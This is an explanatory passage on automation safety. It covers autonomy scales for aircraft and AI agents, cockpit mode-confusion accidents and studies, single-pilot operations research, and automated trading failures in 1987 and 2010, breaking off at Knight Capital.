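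The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) starts from the principle that designers automate tasks, not aircraft. It sorts each task into one of four categories:

- **Assistive:** the automation helps the pilot but can't do the task alone.
- **Supervised:** the automation does the task while the pilot monitors it and can take over.
- **Alternative:** the automation needs no monitoring in the conditions it can handle, and the pilot does the task in the others.
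- **Autonomous:** the pilot has no means of doing the task, so the automation must cope with every possible condition.

These categories are more useful than a single number for assigning duties, because each one specifies whether the pilot has to monitor the automation and needs the skill to take over. The railway grades are also defined task by task, while other bodies, including the European aviation regulator EASA, have kept numbered levels.

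### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents by the user's role. They illustrate all five levels with the same agent, the same tools and the same request for a report on the economic effects of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
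| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice, and the user can request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or before consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | The user can read the logs and switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues hold the agent constant because they consider autonomy a design choice, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a simple program do sums all day unsupervised. They also treat agency, their term for what an agent's tools allow it to do, as separate.

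A higher level isn't necessarily better. They suggest level 4 for work with many low-stakes decisions, but worry that bored users will approve whatever appears. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, though it might be justified in a closed test environment.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes that an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, issue "autonomy certificates". A developer would submit an agent with evidence that it stays at or below a certain level of autonomy. The body would run its own tests, then certify a maximum level for that agent with those tools in that environment. A developer who added a tool or moved the agent to a new environment would need to renew the certificate.

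To find the level, a tester would first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reached a chosen success rate, it would count as level 5. Otherwise the tester would add approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent reached that rate. This seems to make the level depend on capability, which the definition leaves out. An agent that gives its user only an off switch is at level 5 by definition, but the test would not place it there if it kept failing the tasks. A certificate needs to establish what the agent will do without asking, including when it does the job badly.

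### One coding agent, three scales

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent edits files and runs tests without asking, then shows the programmer what it changed. It needs approval before sending the code to a shared repository. The programmer can interrupt at any time and edit the files by hand.

| Scale | Rating |
|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 7 for editing, 5 for sending the code |
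| SAE International, by analogy | 2 or 3, or no rating |
| Feng and colleagues | 4 by when it asks, 2 by the user's power to take over |

The agent gets two ratings for one job on the ten-level scale, which illustrates the Defense Science Board's objection. The five user roles don't fit neatly either. The agent seeks approval only for a consequential step, as at level 4, but the programmer can take over the work directly, as at level 2.

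The driving scale is the hardest to apply to a coding agent. The agent resembles a level 2 car if the programmer has to check its work as it happens, and a level 3 car if it can work unattended until it needs help. But level 3 assumes that the system can recognise the limits of its operational design domain, and a request like "fix this bug" doesn't define any. Calling the domain unlimited would suggest level 5, but the agent can't fix every bug. On the SAE scale, the person also chooses the destination, whereas a coding agent may have to work out what counts as fixed.

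If the programmer turns off the approval step, the rating for sending code rises from 5 to 7 and the user's role moves towards observer, although the agent's abilities haven't changed. If the programmer instead gives the agent the password to a live customer database and leaves the approval rules alone, none of the ratings has to change, but a mistake could now destroy customers' records. An autonomy certificate might lapse because the agent's environment has changed, but the developer must renew it and may not know that the programmer has shared the password.

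## Mode confusion and automation surprises in the cockpit since the 1980s

A rating on any of these scales assumes that the person in charge knows what the machine is set to do. Airline pilots have sometimes been wrong about that, with fatal results.

A mode is a setting that determines what an automated system does with a given input. A car's accelerator moves the car forwards in drive and backwards in reverse, so a driver who is mistaken about the gear can back up when they meant to go forwards. Mode confusion is a person's mistaken belief about which mode the automation is in. It often leads to an automation surprise, in which the automation does something its user did not expect.

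### Why modes multiplied

Sperry's stabiliser of 1914 did one thing. By the early 1980s, new airliners such as the Boeing 767 and the Airbus A310 had flight management computers, which could follow a stored route and work out an economical climb or descent. Airlines wanted the fuel savings, and the automation also helped them fly large jets with two pilots instead of three. But there are several sensible ways to descend, and engineers provided a mode for each. These are some of the modes on an Airbus A320:

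| Mode | What the autopilot controls by moving the nose | What the automatic throttle does |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude hold | Height | Holds the selected speed |
| Vertical speed | Feet of descent per minute | Holds the selected speed |
| Flight path angle | Angle of descent | Holds the selected speed |
| Open descent | Speed | Stays at idle |

In the first three modes the throttle controls the speed, and in open descent the pitch of the nose does. A pilot who mistakes open descent for one of the other modes may be relying on the throttle to control the speed when it is not doing so.

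The autopilot can also change modes without a command from the pilots at that moment. In a climb, pilots select a target altitude, and as the aircraft approaches it, the autopilot leaves climb mode, levels off and switches to altitude hold. Other changes protect the aircraft. An A320 with its flaps in the second position has a speed limit of 200 knots. If it reaches 204 knots while descending in vertical speed mode, the autopilot abandons the selected rate and switches to open descent or open climb, depending on the selected altitude. Pilots on an approach often select a higher altitude in advance in case they have to abandon the landing, so a small excess of speed can turn a descent into a climb. In September 1994, a similar change on a Tarom Airbus A310 near Paris led to a steep climb and a stall, from which the pilots recovered.

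A strip of abbreviations along the top of each pilot's main display shows the automation's current modes. When a mode changes on the A320, a white box appears around the new abbreviation for ten seconds. A pilot has to look within about two degrees of the strip to read it. Someone looking elsewhere on the same display may notice the box appear without knowing what is in it, and someone working on a navigation problem on the next screen may not notice it at all.

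### Strasbourg, 1992

On 20 January 1992 an Air Inter A320 approaching Strasbourg in cloud and darkness hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) traces the accident to a descent at about 3,300 feet a minute, four times the normal rate.

The captain had planned to use a different runway, with a radio beam to guide the descent. When the controller warned of a delay, he agreed to an approach without one. He worked out that it needed a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The rate that this angle produces depends on the speed over the ground. At 145 knots, an ordinary speed for the last part of an approach, an aircraft covers about 14,700 feet a minute:

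14,700 × tan 3.3° ≈ 850 feet a minute

The A320 used one knob and one display window for both descent angle and descent rate. In flight path angle mode, the window showed a 3.3-degree descent as "-3.3". In vertical speed mode, it left off the last two zeros, so "-33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. A pilot who dialled in "-33" in vertical speed mode, intending a 3.3-degree descent, would see nearly the number he expected.

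The button that switched between the two modes was in the middle of the panel, some distance from the knob. A pilot could easily be interrupted between using one and using the other, and a pilot in a hurry could start a descent with the knob alone. An identical button right beside the knob showed the altitude in metres. Small letters in the window identified the mode, but the digits were three times as large.

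The descent began about 2,400 feet above the height of the crash site. At 3,300 feet a minute, the crew had about 43 seconds to notice a mistake before losing that much height, compared with nearly three minutes at 850 feet a minute. They spent most of that time steering, because the controller's directions had left them to one side of the approach path. One instrument showed the rate of descent, with its needle at the end of the scale and its figures in amber. The captain noticed that the speed was too high and extended the airbrakes without asking why it was. About 16 seconds before the impact, he remarked that they would have to watch the descent, and the co-pilot went on talking about the turn.

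The investigators could not establish how the descent began. They considered it quite probable that the crew had confused the modes or entered the wrong value, and very improbable that the equipment had failed. They criticized the design for making such a slip likely and hard to detect, especially for pilots new to the aircraft. The captain had 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot 61. But the investigators also found that the pilots hardly communicated, left out required announcements and skipped the checks of height against distance that would have revealed the error.

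At least two very similar incidents had already happened in other countries, but neither the manufacturer nor the certification authorities knew of them. One airline had forbidden its crews to use the flight path angle mode because it did not want to pay for the extra training.

### Pilots against autopilots at Moscow and Nagoya

At Strasbourg the autopilot followed its settings and the crew failed to notice. In two other accidents the pilots noticed at once that the aircraft was flying abnormally, but fought the autopilot without realising that it was countering their inputs.

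On 11 February 1991 an Interflug A310 was about to land at Moscow when the controller told the pilots to go around because the runway was occupied. They selected go-around mode and the autopilot began to climb. The captain thought the nose was too high and pushed the control column forward, believing that this would disconnect the autopilot. It would have done so in most modes but not in go-around mode, presumably because the designers wanted to prevent accidental disconnection close to the ground.

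An airliner's tail has two surfaces that raise or lower the nose. The control column moves the elevators, which are hinged flaps, and the trim system slowly turns the whole horizontal stabiliser, which has much more effect. As the captain pushed the elevators nose-down, the autopilot turned the stabiliser nose-up to return to its planned climb. When the aircraft reached the selected altitude, the autopilot changed mode, and the same push on the column now disconnected it with the stabiliser still far out of position. The crew didn't notice the disconnection. The aircraft climbed almost vertically and stalled four times in about six minutes before the pilots reduced thrust and regained control. None of the 109 people on board was hurt.

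The German investigators found no fault in the equipment. They concluded that the pilots, who had spent most of their careers on an older Soviet airliner, did not understand how the autopilot worked in go-around mode.

Three years later the same conflict killed 264 of the 271 people on a China Airlines A300 at Nagoya, Japan. On 26 April 1994 the first officer was flying the approach by hand when he accidentally touched the lever that selects go-around mode. The thrust increased and the aircraft rose above the glide path. The captain told him to cancel the mode, but it stayed on. The crew then engaged the autopilot, perhaps hoping it would return the aircraft to the glide path. The autopilot commanded a climb, and the first officer pushed the column forward to keep descending.

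The stabiliser moved almost to its nose-up limit, and the crew had no direct warning that it was opposing their inputs. When the aircraft got too close to a stall, an automatic protection added full thrust, which also pushed the nose up because the engines were under the wings. The captain took over and tried to go around. The nose rose past 50 degrees, and the aircraft stalled and hit the ground beside the runway.

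Airbus had already designed a remedy. In June 1993 it offered airlines a modification that made the autopilot disconnect if a pilot pushed hard on the column in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus recommended the change but did not make it mandatory, and China Airlines had planned to fit it when the computers next needed repair. Japan's investigators included both decisions among the causes, along with the accidental use of the lever, poor coordination between the pilots and a captain who took over too late. (An automatic system that moved the stabiliser against the pilots also brought down two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019, though a false sensor reading set it off.)

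### San Francisco, 2013

On 6 July 2013, the crew of an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco expected the automation to do something it had stopped doing. The weather was clear, but the glide path transmitter was out of service, so the captain, who was still training on the 777, had to judge the descent himself, and he was too high.

He selected a mode called "flight level change" to descend faster. But he had already set the target altitude to 3,000 feet in case of a missed approach, so the aircraft began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In flight level change mode, moving the levers by hand put the automatic throttle into "hold", so it left the levers wherever the pilot had put them. The captain assumed it would still maintain the speed.

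Over the next minute or so, the speed fell past the target of 137 knots to a low of about 103. Nobody reacted until the last few seconds, when it was too late to climb away. The tail struck the sea wall in front of the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died. On other settings the automatic throttle would have added power when the speed became too low, but in hold it did not. Three years earlier, an FAA test pilot had raised a concern about the same behaviour in the Boeing 787.

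The NTSB mainly blamed the Asiana crew for mishandling the descent, failing to watch their speed and delaying the go-around, and the captain for unintentionally switching off the speed control. It said the complexity of the throttle and autopilot also contributed, as did the poor explanation of them in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training.

That ranking is debatable. Monitoring the speed is among the first things a pilot learns, and three pilots in the cockpit failed to do it. But a pilot who has used a device many times and seen it hold the speed nearly every time has good reason to expect it to do so again. The crews in all four accidents made mistakes that a better design would have made less likely or easier to correct.

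### Experiments on mode awareness and manual skill

Accident reports cannot show how common mode confusion is on ordinary flights. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, two American researchers, tested for it in simulators. In a 1994 study, they gave 20 experienced Boeing 737 pilots a series of tasks with the flight management system. The pilots managed the routine tasks, but many had trouble predicting what the automation would do next or handling unusual events under time pressure. When asked how they would abandon a take-off at low speed, most did not mention disconnecting the automatic throttle, which would otherwise push the thrust levers forward again.

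Sarter and Woods then studied the more automated A320. They collected accounts of automation surprises from 167 A320 pilots and, in a second study, published in 2000, had 18 of them fly a 90-minute simulator trip with awkward events built in. The titles of both papers describe the pilots' task as team play with "a powerful and independent agent". This meant automation that could start actions without a new command, in a cockpit where changing one setting could alter several others. Pilots still made mode errors in the simulator, but Sarter and Woods saw a shift towards a different kind of mistake, in which the aircraft did something undesirable and the pilot stepped in late or not at all.

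Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulated flight. The pilots looked at speed, height and attitude far more than at the mode display. They often did not check that a mode they had selected had engaged, and often missed automatic mode changes shown on the display. Some looked at the new abbreviation but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. A larger or brighter label would help pilots notice changes, but it would do little to help them understand what the label means.

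Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested Bainbridge's argument that operators lose the skills automation takes over. They had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised, but their mental skills had suffered more. Without the automation, they had more trouble keeping track of their position, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose thoughts had wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse.

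This supports part of Bainbridge's argument and narrows it. Pilots may need practice at keeping track of the flight more urgently than practice at flying by hand. But the studies tested small groups of pilots in simulators, who knew they were being watched. Casner's study also measured each pilot only once, so it could not show how much skill anyone had lost.

### Remedies

According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, an account of the accident for engineers, the revised version of the Strasbourg display shows the full figure, "-3300", so it no longer resembles "-3.3". After Nagoya, regulators made the autopilot modification compulsory. In 2006 the FAA changed its design rules to require that overpowering an autopilot not create a hazard. Changes like these work even for a crew that has forgotten its training, but each one addresses only a confusion that is already known.

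The FAA looked for a more general answer after Nagoya. In 1996 a team that included European specialists published a study of how crews worked with modern cockpits, with 51 recommendations. The study found that pilots often misunderstood what the automation was doing and why. It treated this as a shared problem for designers, trainers and regulators, since none of them had been checking how the whole system worked. In 2013 a working group from government and industry studied the same question and found that mode confusion was still contributing to accidents and incidents, although it could not say how much worse things would have been without the earlier remedies.

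Training has a mixed record too. Soon after Strasbourg, Air Inter stopped pairing two pilots who each had fewer than 300 hours on the A320. This is cheap and probably effective, because at least one of the two has seen more of the aircraft's surprises. In January 2013, the FAA urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. But each mode may behave differently in combination with others, and a course cannot cover every combination.

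Computers can search combinations of autopilot modes and pilot actions before anyone flies them. One such combination occurred in a NASA simulator study that Everett Palmer described in 1995. The crew of an MD-88 was climbing to 5,000 feet, with the autopilot set to level off there. About 1,000 feet below that altitude, the autopilot switched by itself to altitude capture, the mode that prepares to level off. An instant later the captain turned the wheel that sets the rate of climb. That cancelled the capture, and the captain remarked, "Oops, it didn't arm," as the aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet.

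John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, showed how a program called a model checker could find this trap. The analyst writes two small descriptions, each a list of states and the events that lead from one to another. The first describes the autopilot, in which turning the wheel during a capture cancels the levelling-off. The second describes what a pilot believes, which is that the aircraft will level off at the set altitude whatever happens to the rate of climb. The program runs both through every possible sequence of events and reports any sequence that leaves them in disagreement. In this case they disagree after only three steps: the pilot sets the altitude, the capture begins, and the pilot turns the wheel.

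The search is exhaustive only for the descriptions the analyst has written. Pilots hold different beliefs, some of them vague, and a complete autopilot has far more states than this example. The program also cannot estimate whether a trap will confuse one crew a year or one in a century. It is most useful during design, when the logic is still easy to change.

The ground proximity warning may have done more than any of these. It sounds an alarm when the aircraft is too close to the ground or approaching it too fast, regardless of the autopilot's mode or what the crew believes. In the five years before 1975, when the United States began to require it on large airliners, an average of 2.8 American airliners a year flew into the ground under control. There were five such accidents from 1975 to 1978 and three in the 1980s. The Strasbourg aircraft had no such warning. France did not require it,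 and Air Inter had decided against it after trials in the 1970s produced many false alarms. The French investigators thought that with suitable procedures the crew would very probably have responded to the warning, though they did not claim that it would certainly have prevented the crash.

### Accidents that automation prevents

A list of automation accidents leaves out the flights on which automation helped. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022, one died for every 13.7 million, a risk about 39 times lower. Over the same period, cockpits went from simple autopilots to the systems described here.

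Automation doesn't account for all of this, since engines, weather radar, air traffic control and crew training also improved. A closer comparison is between generations of aircraft flying in the same years. Airbus's accident statistics show that the newest generation, which began with the A320, has the lowest rate of fatal accidents, but Airbus has an interest in that result, and newer aircraft tend to belong to richer airlines. The A320 had three fatal crashes in its first four years, while airlines were learning to use it, and then built up a good record.

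The automated cockpit is very probably safer overall than the one it replaced, but it also brings mode confusion, which has killed hundreds of people. Those deaths are a reason to fix the modes, but a poor reason to go back to flying everything by hand.

### One pilot in the cruise

The safety record has encouraged manufacturers to propose that, on long flights, one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, with both back in their seats for the landing. European rules already let a pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. The proposed rest periods would last 120 to 150 minutes.

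EASA, the European regulator, commissioned Dutch and German aerospace centres to assess whether extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs) and single-pilot operations (SiPOs) could be as safe as present practice. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

One worry was sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. Earlier research suggests it can last up to 35 minutes. In *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) tested it on five crews in an A320 simulator. The pilots arrived at three in the morning after less than four hours' sleep. In two crews, the co-pilot rested for the full period and had been back on duty for 40 minutes when an engine caught fire. In the other three, the captain had to wake the co-pilot early because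 the destination airport had closed, and the fire started three minutes later.

The groggy crews were barely slower at the urgent steps. On average, they pressed the fire button after 1.0 minutes, compared with 0.9, and discharged the second extinguisher after 2.0 minutes, compared with 1.8. Clearing the warning, which was not urgent, took them much longer (6.1 minutes, compared with 2.3), mostly because one crew took 11 minutes. One co-pilot judged himself unfit to help and left the captain to do both jobs.

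These results are only mildly reassuring about sleep inertia. Five crews are too few for a statistical test, and of the three woken co-pilots, the two whose sleep recordings worked had both been in light sleep. The captains' fatigue may have been the bigger problem. Four of the five reported high fatigue while alone, and several believed they had briefly nodded off. They weren't allowed coffee or snacks, which probably made it worse. The crews whose rest was interrupted also said it was hard to work as a team again because the co-pilot had slept through what happened.

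Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, put nine crews through two emergencies in an A350 simulator in Munich. A passenger fell ill in one, and two hydraulic systems failed in the other. The captain was the resting pilot, but stayed awake in a briefing room or coffee bar. The co-pilot had to decide when to call for help and then carry on alone for 15 minutes, the time allowed for a captain to recover from sleep inertia.

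Most co-pilots coped, helped by an autopilot that kept working after both failures. Three rated their mental workload during the hydraulic failure above 8 out of 10. One switched off the autopilot by accident and noticed only because another alarm sounded. Another chose a diversion airport that was closed, the kind of error a second pilot usually catches within moments, and realised the mistake while explaining the decision to the returning captain.

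The captains broke the 15-minute rule by joining in early in five of the nine runs with the sick passenger and six of the nine with the hydraulic failure. Several said that a fixed wait felt artificial. A captain responsible for the aircraft will find it hard to sit and watch, and people who have just woken are poor judges of how alert they are.

For more than forty years the FAA granted exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna jets certified for two. In September 2026 its *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* announced the end of the practice, citing safety concerns and widespread non-compliance. Some other small jets are still approved for a single pilot, provided they have specified equipment such as a working autopilot. Any safety case for flying alone relies on people keeping to such conditions.

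A second pilot also notices when the first is ill. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American accident data from the 1980s. On scheduled airline flights, pilots became incapacitated 51 times, and the other pilot landed safely every time. On charter and similar flights, pilots became incapacitated 32 times, and 32 people died, all on flights with a single pilot. Complete collapse is rare, but in a survey of more than 4,000 pilots, respondents reported noticing a subtly impaired colleague, sometimes impaired just by tiredness, about twice in every 1,000 flight hours.

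In one simulation study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to detect that a fellow pilot was incapacitated. Cameras, heart monitors and eye trackers are not yet as reliable as a fellow pilot, according to Zon and Roelen, and a program that looks for illogical commands has little to check during a quiet cruise, when the pilot gives none. A system such as Garmin's Emergency Autoland would be some help if the pilot collapsed, but it would first have to detect the collapse. A pilot flying alone also can't leave the seat to use the toilet, which healthy pilots do about once every two hours.

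Equivalent safety is a demanding standard because whoever proposes the change must show that each of the second pilot's jobs will still be done at least as well. The researchers could not show this for detecting incapacitation, cross-checking or the minutes after waking, partly because the manufacturers had not given them details of the systems meant to fill those gaps. Without those details, nobody could estimate how well the systems would work. The simulator trials could not settle the question either, because every A350 crew began its emergencies with one pilot alone, which left no two-pilot group for comparison. Even if all 18 runs had been flawless, they would only have supported a failure rate below about one in six, whereas airlines measure fatal accidents per million flights.

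None of this proves that cruising with one pilot at the controls must be less safe. The researchers could not say, for instance, whether the extra sleep would leave pilots fresher for the landing, when many accidents happen. Gilbert's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* quotes EASA's conclusion, which takes "the current cockpit design" as its reference. The agency now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors the pilot's alertness, and to prove its benefits first on normal flights with two pilots. Those flights could show how often the new systems miss something that a human colleague notices, but they would show less about how a tired pilot copes while the colleague is asleep.

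## Failures of automated trading, 1987 to 2012

A program that sells shares can lower their price, and other people's programs may then sell too, whereas an autopilot that corrects for a downdraught doesn't make the downdraught stronger. Trading programs can therefore do great damage even when their instructions are about as narrow as "hold 10,000 feet".

### Orders, order books and liquidity

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity. A limit order names the worst price its sender will accept, while a market order takes the best price available. The exchange's computer keeps the unfilled limit orders in a list called the order book. This is a made-up one for a single share:

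| Offers to buy | Offers to sell |
|---|---|
| 100 shares at $9.99 | 200 shares at $10.01 |
| 300 shares at $9.98 | 300 shares at $10.02 |
| 400 shares at $9.95 | 500 shares at $10.05 |

Suppose someone sends a market order to sell 600 shares. The computer matches it with the highest offers to buy first, so 100 shares sell at $9.99, 300 at $9.98 and 200 at $9.95. The best remaining offer to buy is now four cents lower.

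Liquidity is the ability to trade a large amount quickly without moving the price much. If buyers had wanted another 10,000 shares at $9.98, the same sale would have moved the price by only one cent. Liquidity differs from volume, which is the amount that has already traded. Traders can cancel limit orders, so the liquidity in the book at noon may be gone a minute later. Many orders come from market makers, firms that buy and sell all day and profit from the small gap between their buying and selling prices. They avoid holding much at once, so they will buy only a limited amount from a determined seller.

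A fund with a lot to sell usually splits the sale into small orders. According to the official summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), it can hire a broker, enter the orders by hand or use an execution algorithm, which can take price, time or volume into account. The user specifies what to sell, how much and within what limits, and the algorithm sets the timing and size of each order. Other trading programs also choose whether to buy or sell.

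### October 1987

Portfolio insurance was a strategy for large investors, such as pension funds, that wanted to profit from a rising market and limit their losses in a falling one. A computer model calculated how much of an investor's portfolio to keep in shares at each market level.

In a simplified version, a fund has $100 million and aims never to fall below $80 million. The $20 million difference is its cushion. Its rule is to hold three times the cushion in shares, so it starts with $60 million in shares and $40 million in cash.

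| Market falls by | Shares now worth | Whole fund | Cushion | Shares allowed | Must sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $54m | $94m | $14m | $42m | $12m |
| 20% | $48m | $88m | $8m | $24m | $24m |

For every $1 million the fund loses, it must sell another $2 million of shares. This is harmless if the fund is too small to affect the price. But if funds that own a large part of the market all follow the rule, their sales lower the price, and they then have to sell more.

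Commercial models were more elaborate. They imitated a put option, a contract that guarantees its owner a minimum selling price, and were supposed to cost less than buying one. Vendors sold the idea to too many investors, according to stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a recollection by someone who worked on the official inquiry. The inquiry, led by Nicholas Brady, found that between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares were under portfolio insurance (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988). The typical model called for selling more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall.

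Most portfolio insurers sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a basket of shares, because this was quicker and cheaper than selling the shares. When futures became unusually cheap, traders called index arbitrageurs bought them and sold the shares, which spread the selling from Chicago's futures market to the New York Stock Exchange.

The fall began on Wednesday 14 October with a bad trade figure and a bill in Congress to remove tax benefits for corporate takeovers. By Friday's close the market was down about 10%. According to the task force, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by then under their models, but had sold less than $4 billion. One investor learned over the weekend that its model required it to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could tell that the insurers were behind, and sold first in the hope of buying back at lower prices.

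On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%. One institution sold shares in 13 batches of almost $100 million each. In the afternoon, delays in the exchange's automated order system discouraged the arbitrageurs who had been buying futures, which then fell far below the price of the shares. Investors took the gap as a warning of further falls. On Tuesday morning futures dropped 27% in just over two hours, until the Chicago exchange suspended trading in them. The Dow then rose 125 points in 45 minutes, but lost almost 100 in the half-hour after futures trading resumed. It recovered that afternoon as large companies announced that they would buy back their own shares.

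The task force blamed an "illusion of liquidity". Each insurer had expected to sell quickly, which would have been realistic if the others had not been selling too.

How much of the crash this explains is disputed. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 1988), which regulates American futures markets, rejected the theory that portfolio insurance and arbitrage had reinforced each other and driven prices down. It argued that their interaction was at most a brief, technical adjustment resulting from a general change in what investors thought shares were worth. GAO, Congress's auditor, named a mixture of economic, political, psychological and trading causes in *Preliminary Observations on the October 1987 Crash* (1988).

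The task force's own figures are consistent with other causes. On Monday the insurers sold about $4 billion of futures and $1.7 billion of shares, roughly a seventh of everything sold on the two main exchanges. London was already down 10% by midday, before New York opened, though a storm had closed the London market on Friday, so some of that fall was delayed. But the insurers' share of sales excludes traders who sold because they expected the insurers to sell. Shares also rose while futures trading was suspended, which fits the task force's account, although one short suspension during a panic is weak evidence. Portfolio insurance probably made the fall faster and deeper, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

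Most of these models still relied on people to carry out their trades. An adviser told the client what to sell, and the insurers' actual sales on Monday were a small fraction of what the models called for. If computers had carried out every instruction at once, the crash might well have been worse.

### 6 May 2010

By 2010 a fund could leave an entire sale to a program. At 2:32 p.m. in New York on 6 May, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500 share index, traded entirely by computer. The group set its execution algorithm to target sales of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. Prices were already unusually volatile that day, and liquidity was falling.

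If 20,000 contracts trade in one minute, the algorithm sells 1,800 in the next. If volume then doubles, it sells 3,600 in the following minute, even if the price has collapsed.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade many times a second, were among the first buyers. They don't hold contracts for long, and they began selling them to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official report on this "hot potato" trading. In about 15 seconds, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half the market's volume, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. Despite so little net buying, those trades could lead to the sale of as many as 2,400 more contracts under the 9% rule.

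The report came from the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading. The blog post *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints the report's lessons, including that high volume "is not necessarily a reliable indicator of market liquidity", although the fund's algorithm treated it as one.

By 2:45:28 buy orders in the book covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number that morning. The Chicago exchange's computer then automatically stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds, as it does when the next orders would move the price too far, which for the E-mini meant six index points. During the pause, traders could add, change or cancel orders but not trade, and an auction then set a new starting price. The price steadied, then rose nearly back to its earlier level by 3:08.

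The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by the pause, and WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the whole sale took 20 minutes, so it must have sold the other 40,000 while the price was recovering. The amount of selling can't explain the crash by itself, because the algorithm sold more while the price was rising than while it was falling. The shortage of buyers before the pause must have mattered too.

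The pause covered only the E-mini, and the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms that normally offered to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, and WatersTechnology describes how they held back when this happened. Market orders kept arriving, some from small investors who had left instructions to sell automatically if a share fell to a certain price. With those firms holding back, these orders matched whatever offers remained in the book, including placeholder prices that nobody had expected to trade at. Accenture fell from $40 to a penny and recovered within seconds, and Apple, normally about $250, traded at $100,000, according to Korsmo (2014). Over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

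Withdrawing from the market is close to a safe state for a single firm, because it stops new losses. But when many firms withdrew together, they removed the liquidity that everyone else's orders depended on.

### Other explanations for the flash crash

Many people suspected the high-frequency traders. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues tested whether these firms had behaved unusually. They used records of every E-mini trade over four days by more than 15,000 accounts. From the accounts that traded constantly but held little, they picked the 16 most active. For each second, they compared the change in these accounts' holdings with changes in the price. They then checked whether the relationship was different during the fall than in the three days before.

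The study found that the pattern changed for slower market makers, but it found no significant overall change for the fast traders. The fast traders also could not have absorbed the sale, because together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts.

The result suggests that the fast traders' programs were working as usual, but they could still have made the fall worse. Shortly before the pause, they rapidly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further. Selling a small holding quickly is routine in a busy market, but it is much more disruptive when buyers are bidding for only about 1,000 contracts.

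The paper by Kirilenko and colleagues is not an independent check on the official report, because the regulators relied partly on an early version of it and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as staff or contractors. Varma (2010), in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, questioned the official emphasis on an algorithm that aimed for only 9% of the volume. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the fund only placed offers for others to accept, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half its orders were market orders, which trade immediately. They suggested that the usual arbitrage between the E-mini and a separate fund tracking the same index had broken down. Easley and colleagues saw warning signs in the pattern of trades hours before the fund began selling.

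Five years later, police in London arrested another suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house near Heathrow. Sarao had been spoofing, which means placing orders intending to cancel them, so that others misjudge how many people want to buy or sell. A program that reads the order book for signs of selling is an obvious target. Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reported that Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count each of spoofing and wire fraud. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, after prosecutors praised his help in catching others.

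Sarao's plea establishes that he manipulated the market, but not how much of the crash he caused. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his bogus trades "may have contributed". The fund's sale remains the best-supported trigger, and the spoofing may have helped thin a nervous market before the sale began.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

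Knight Capital, a broker, handled about a tenth of trading in American listed shares. In 2012 it lost more than $460 million after a 45-minute software failure. The main account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

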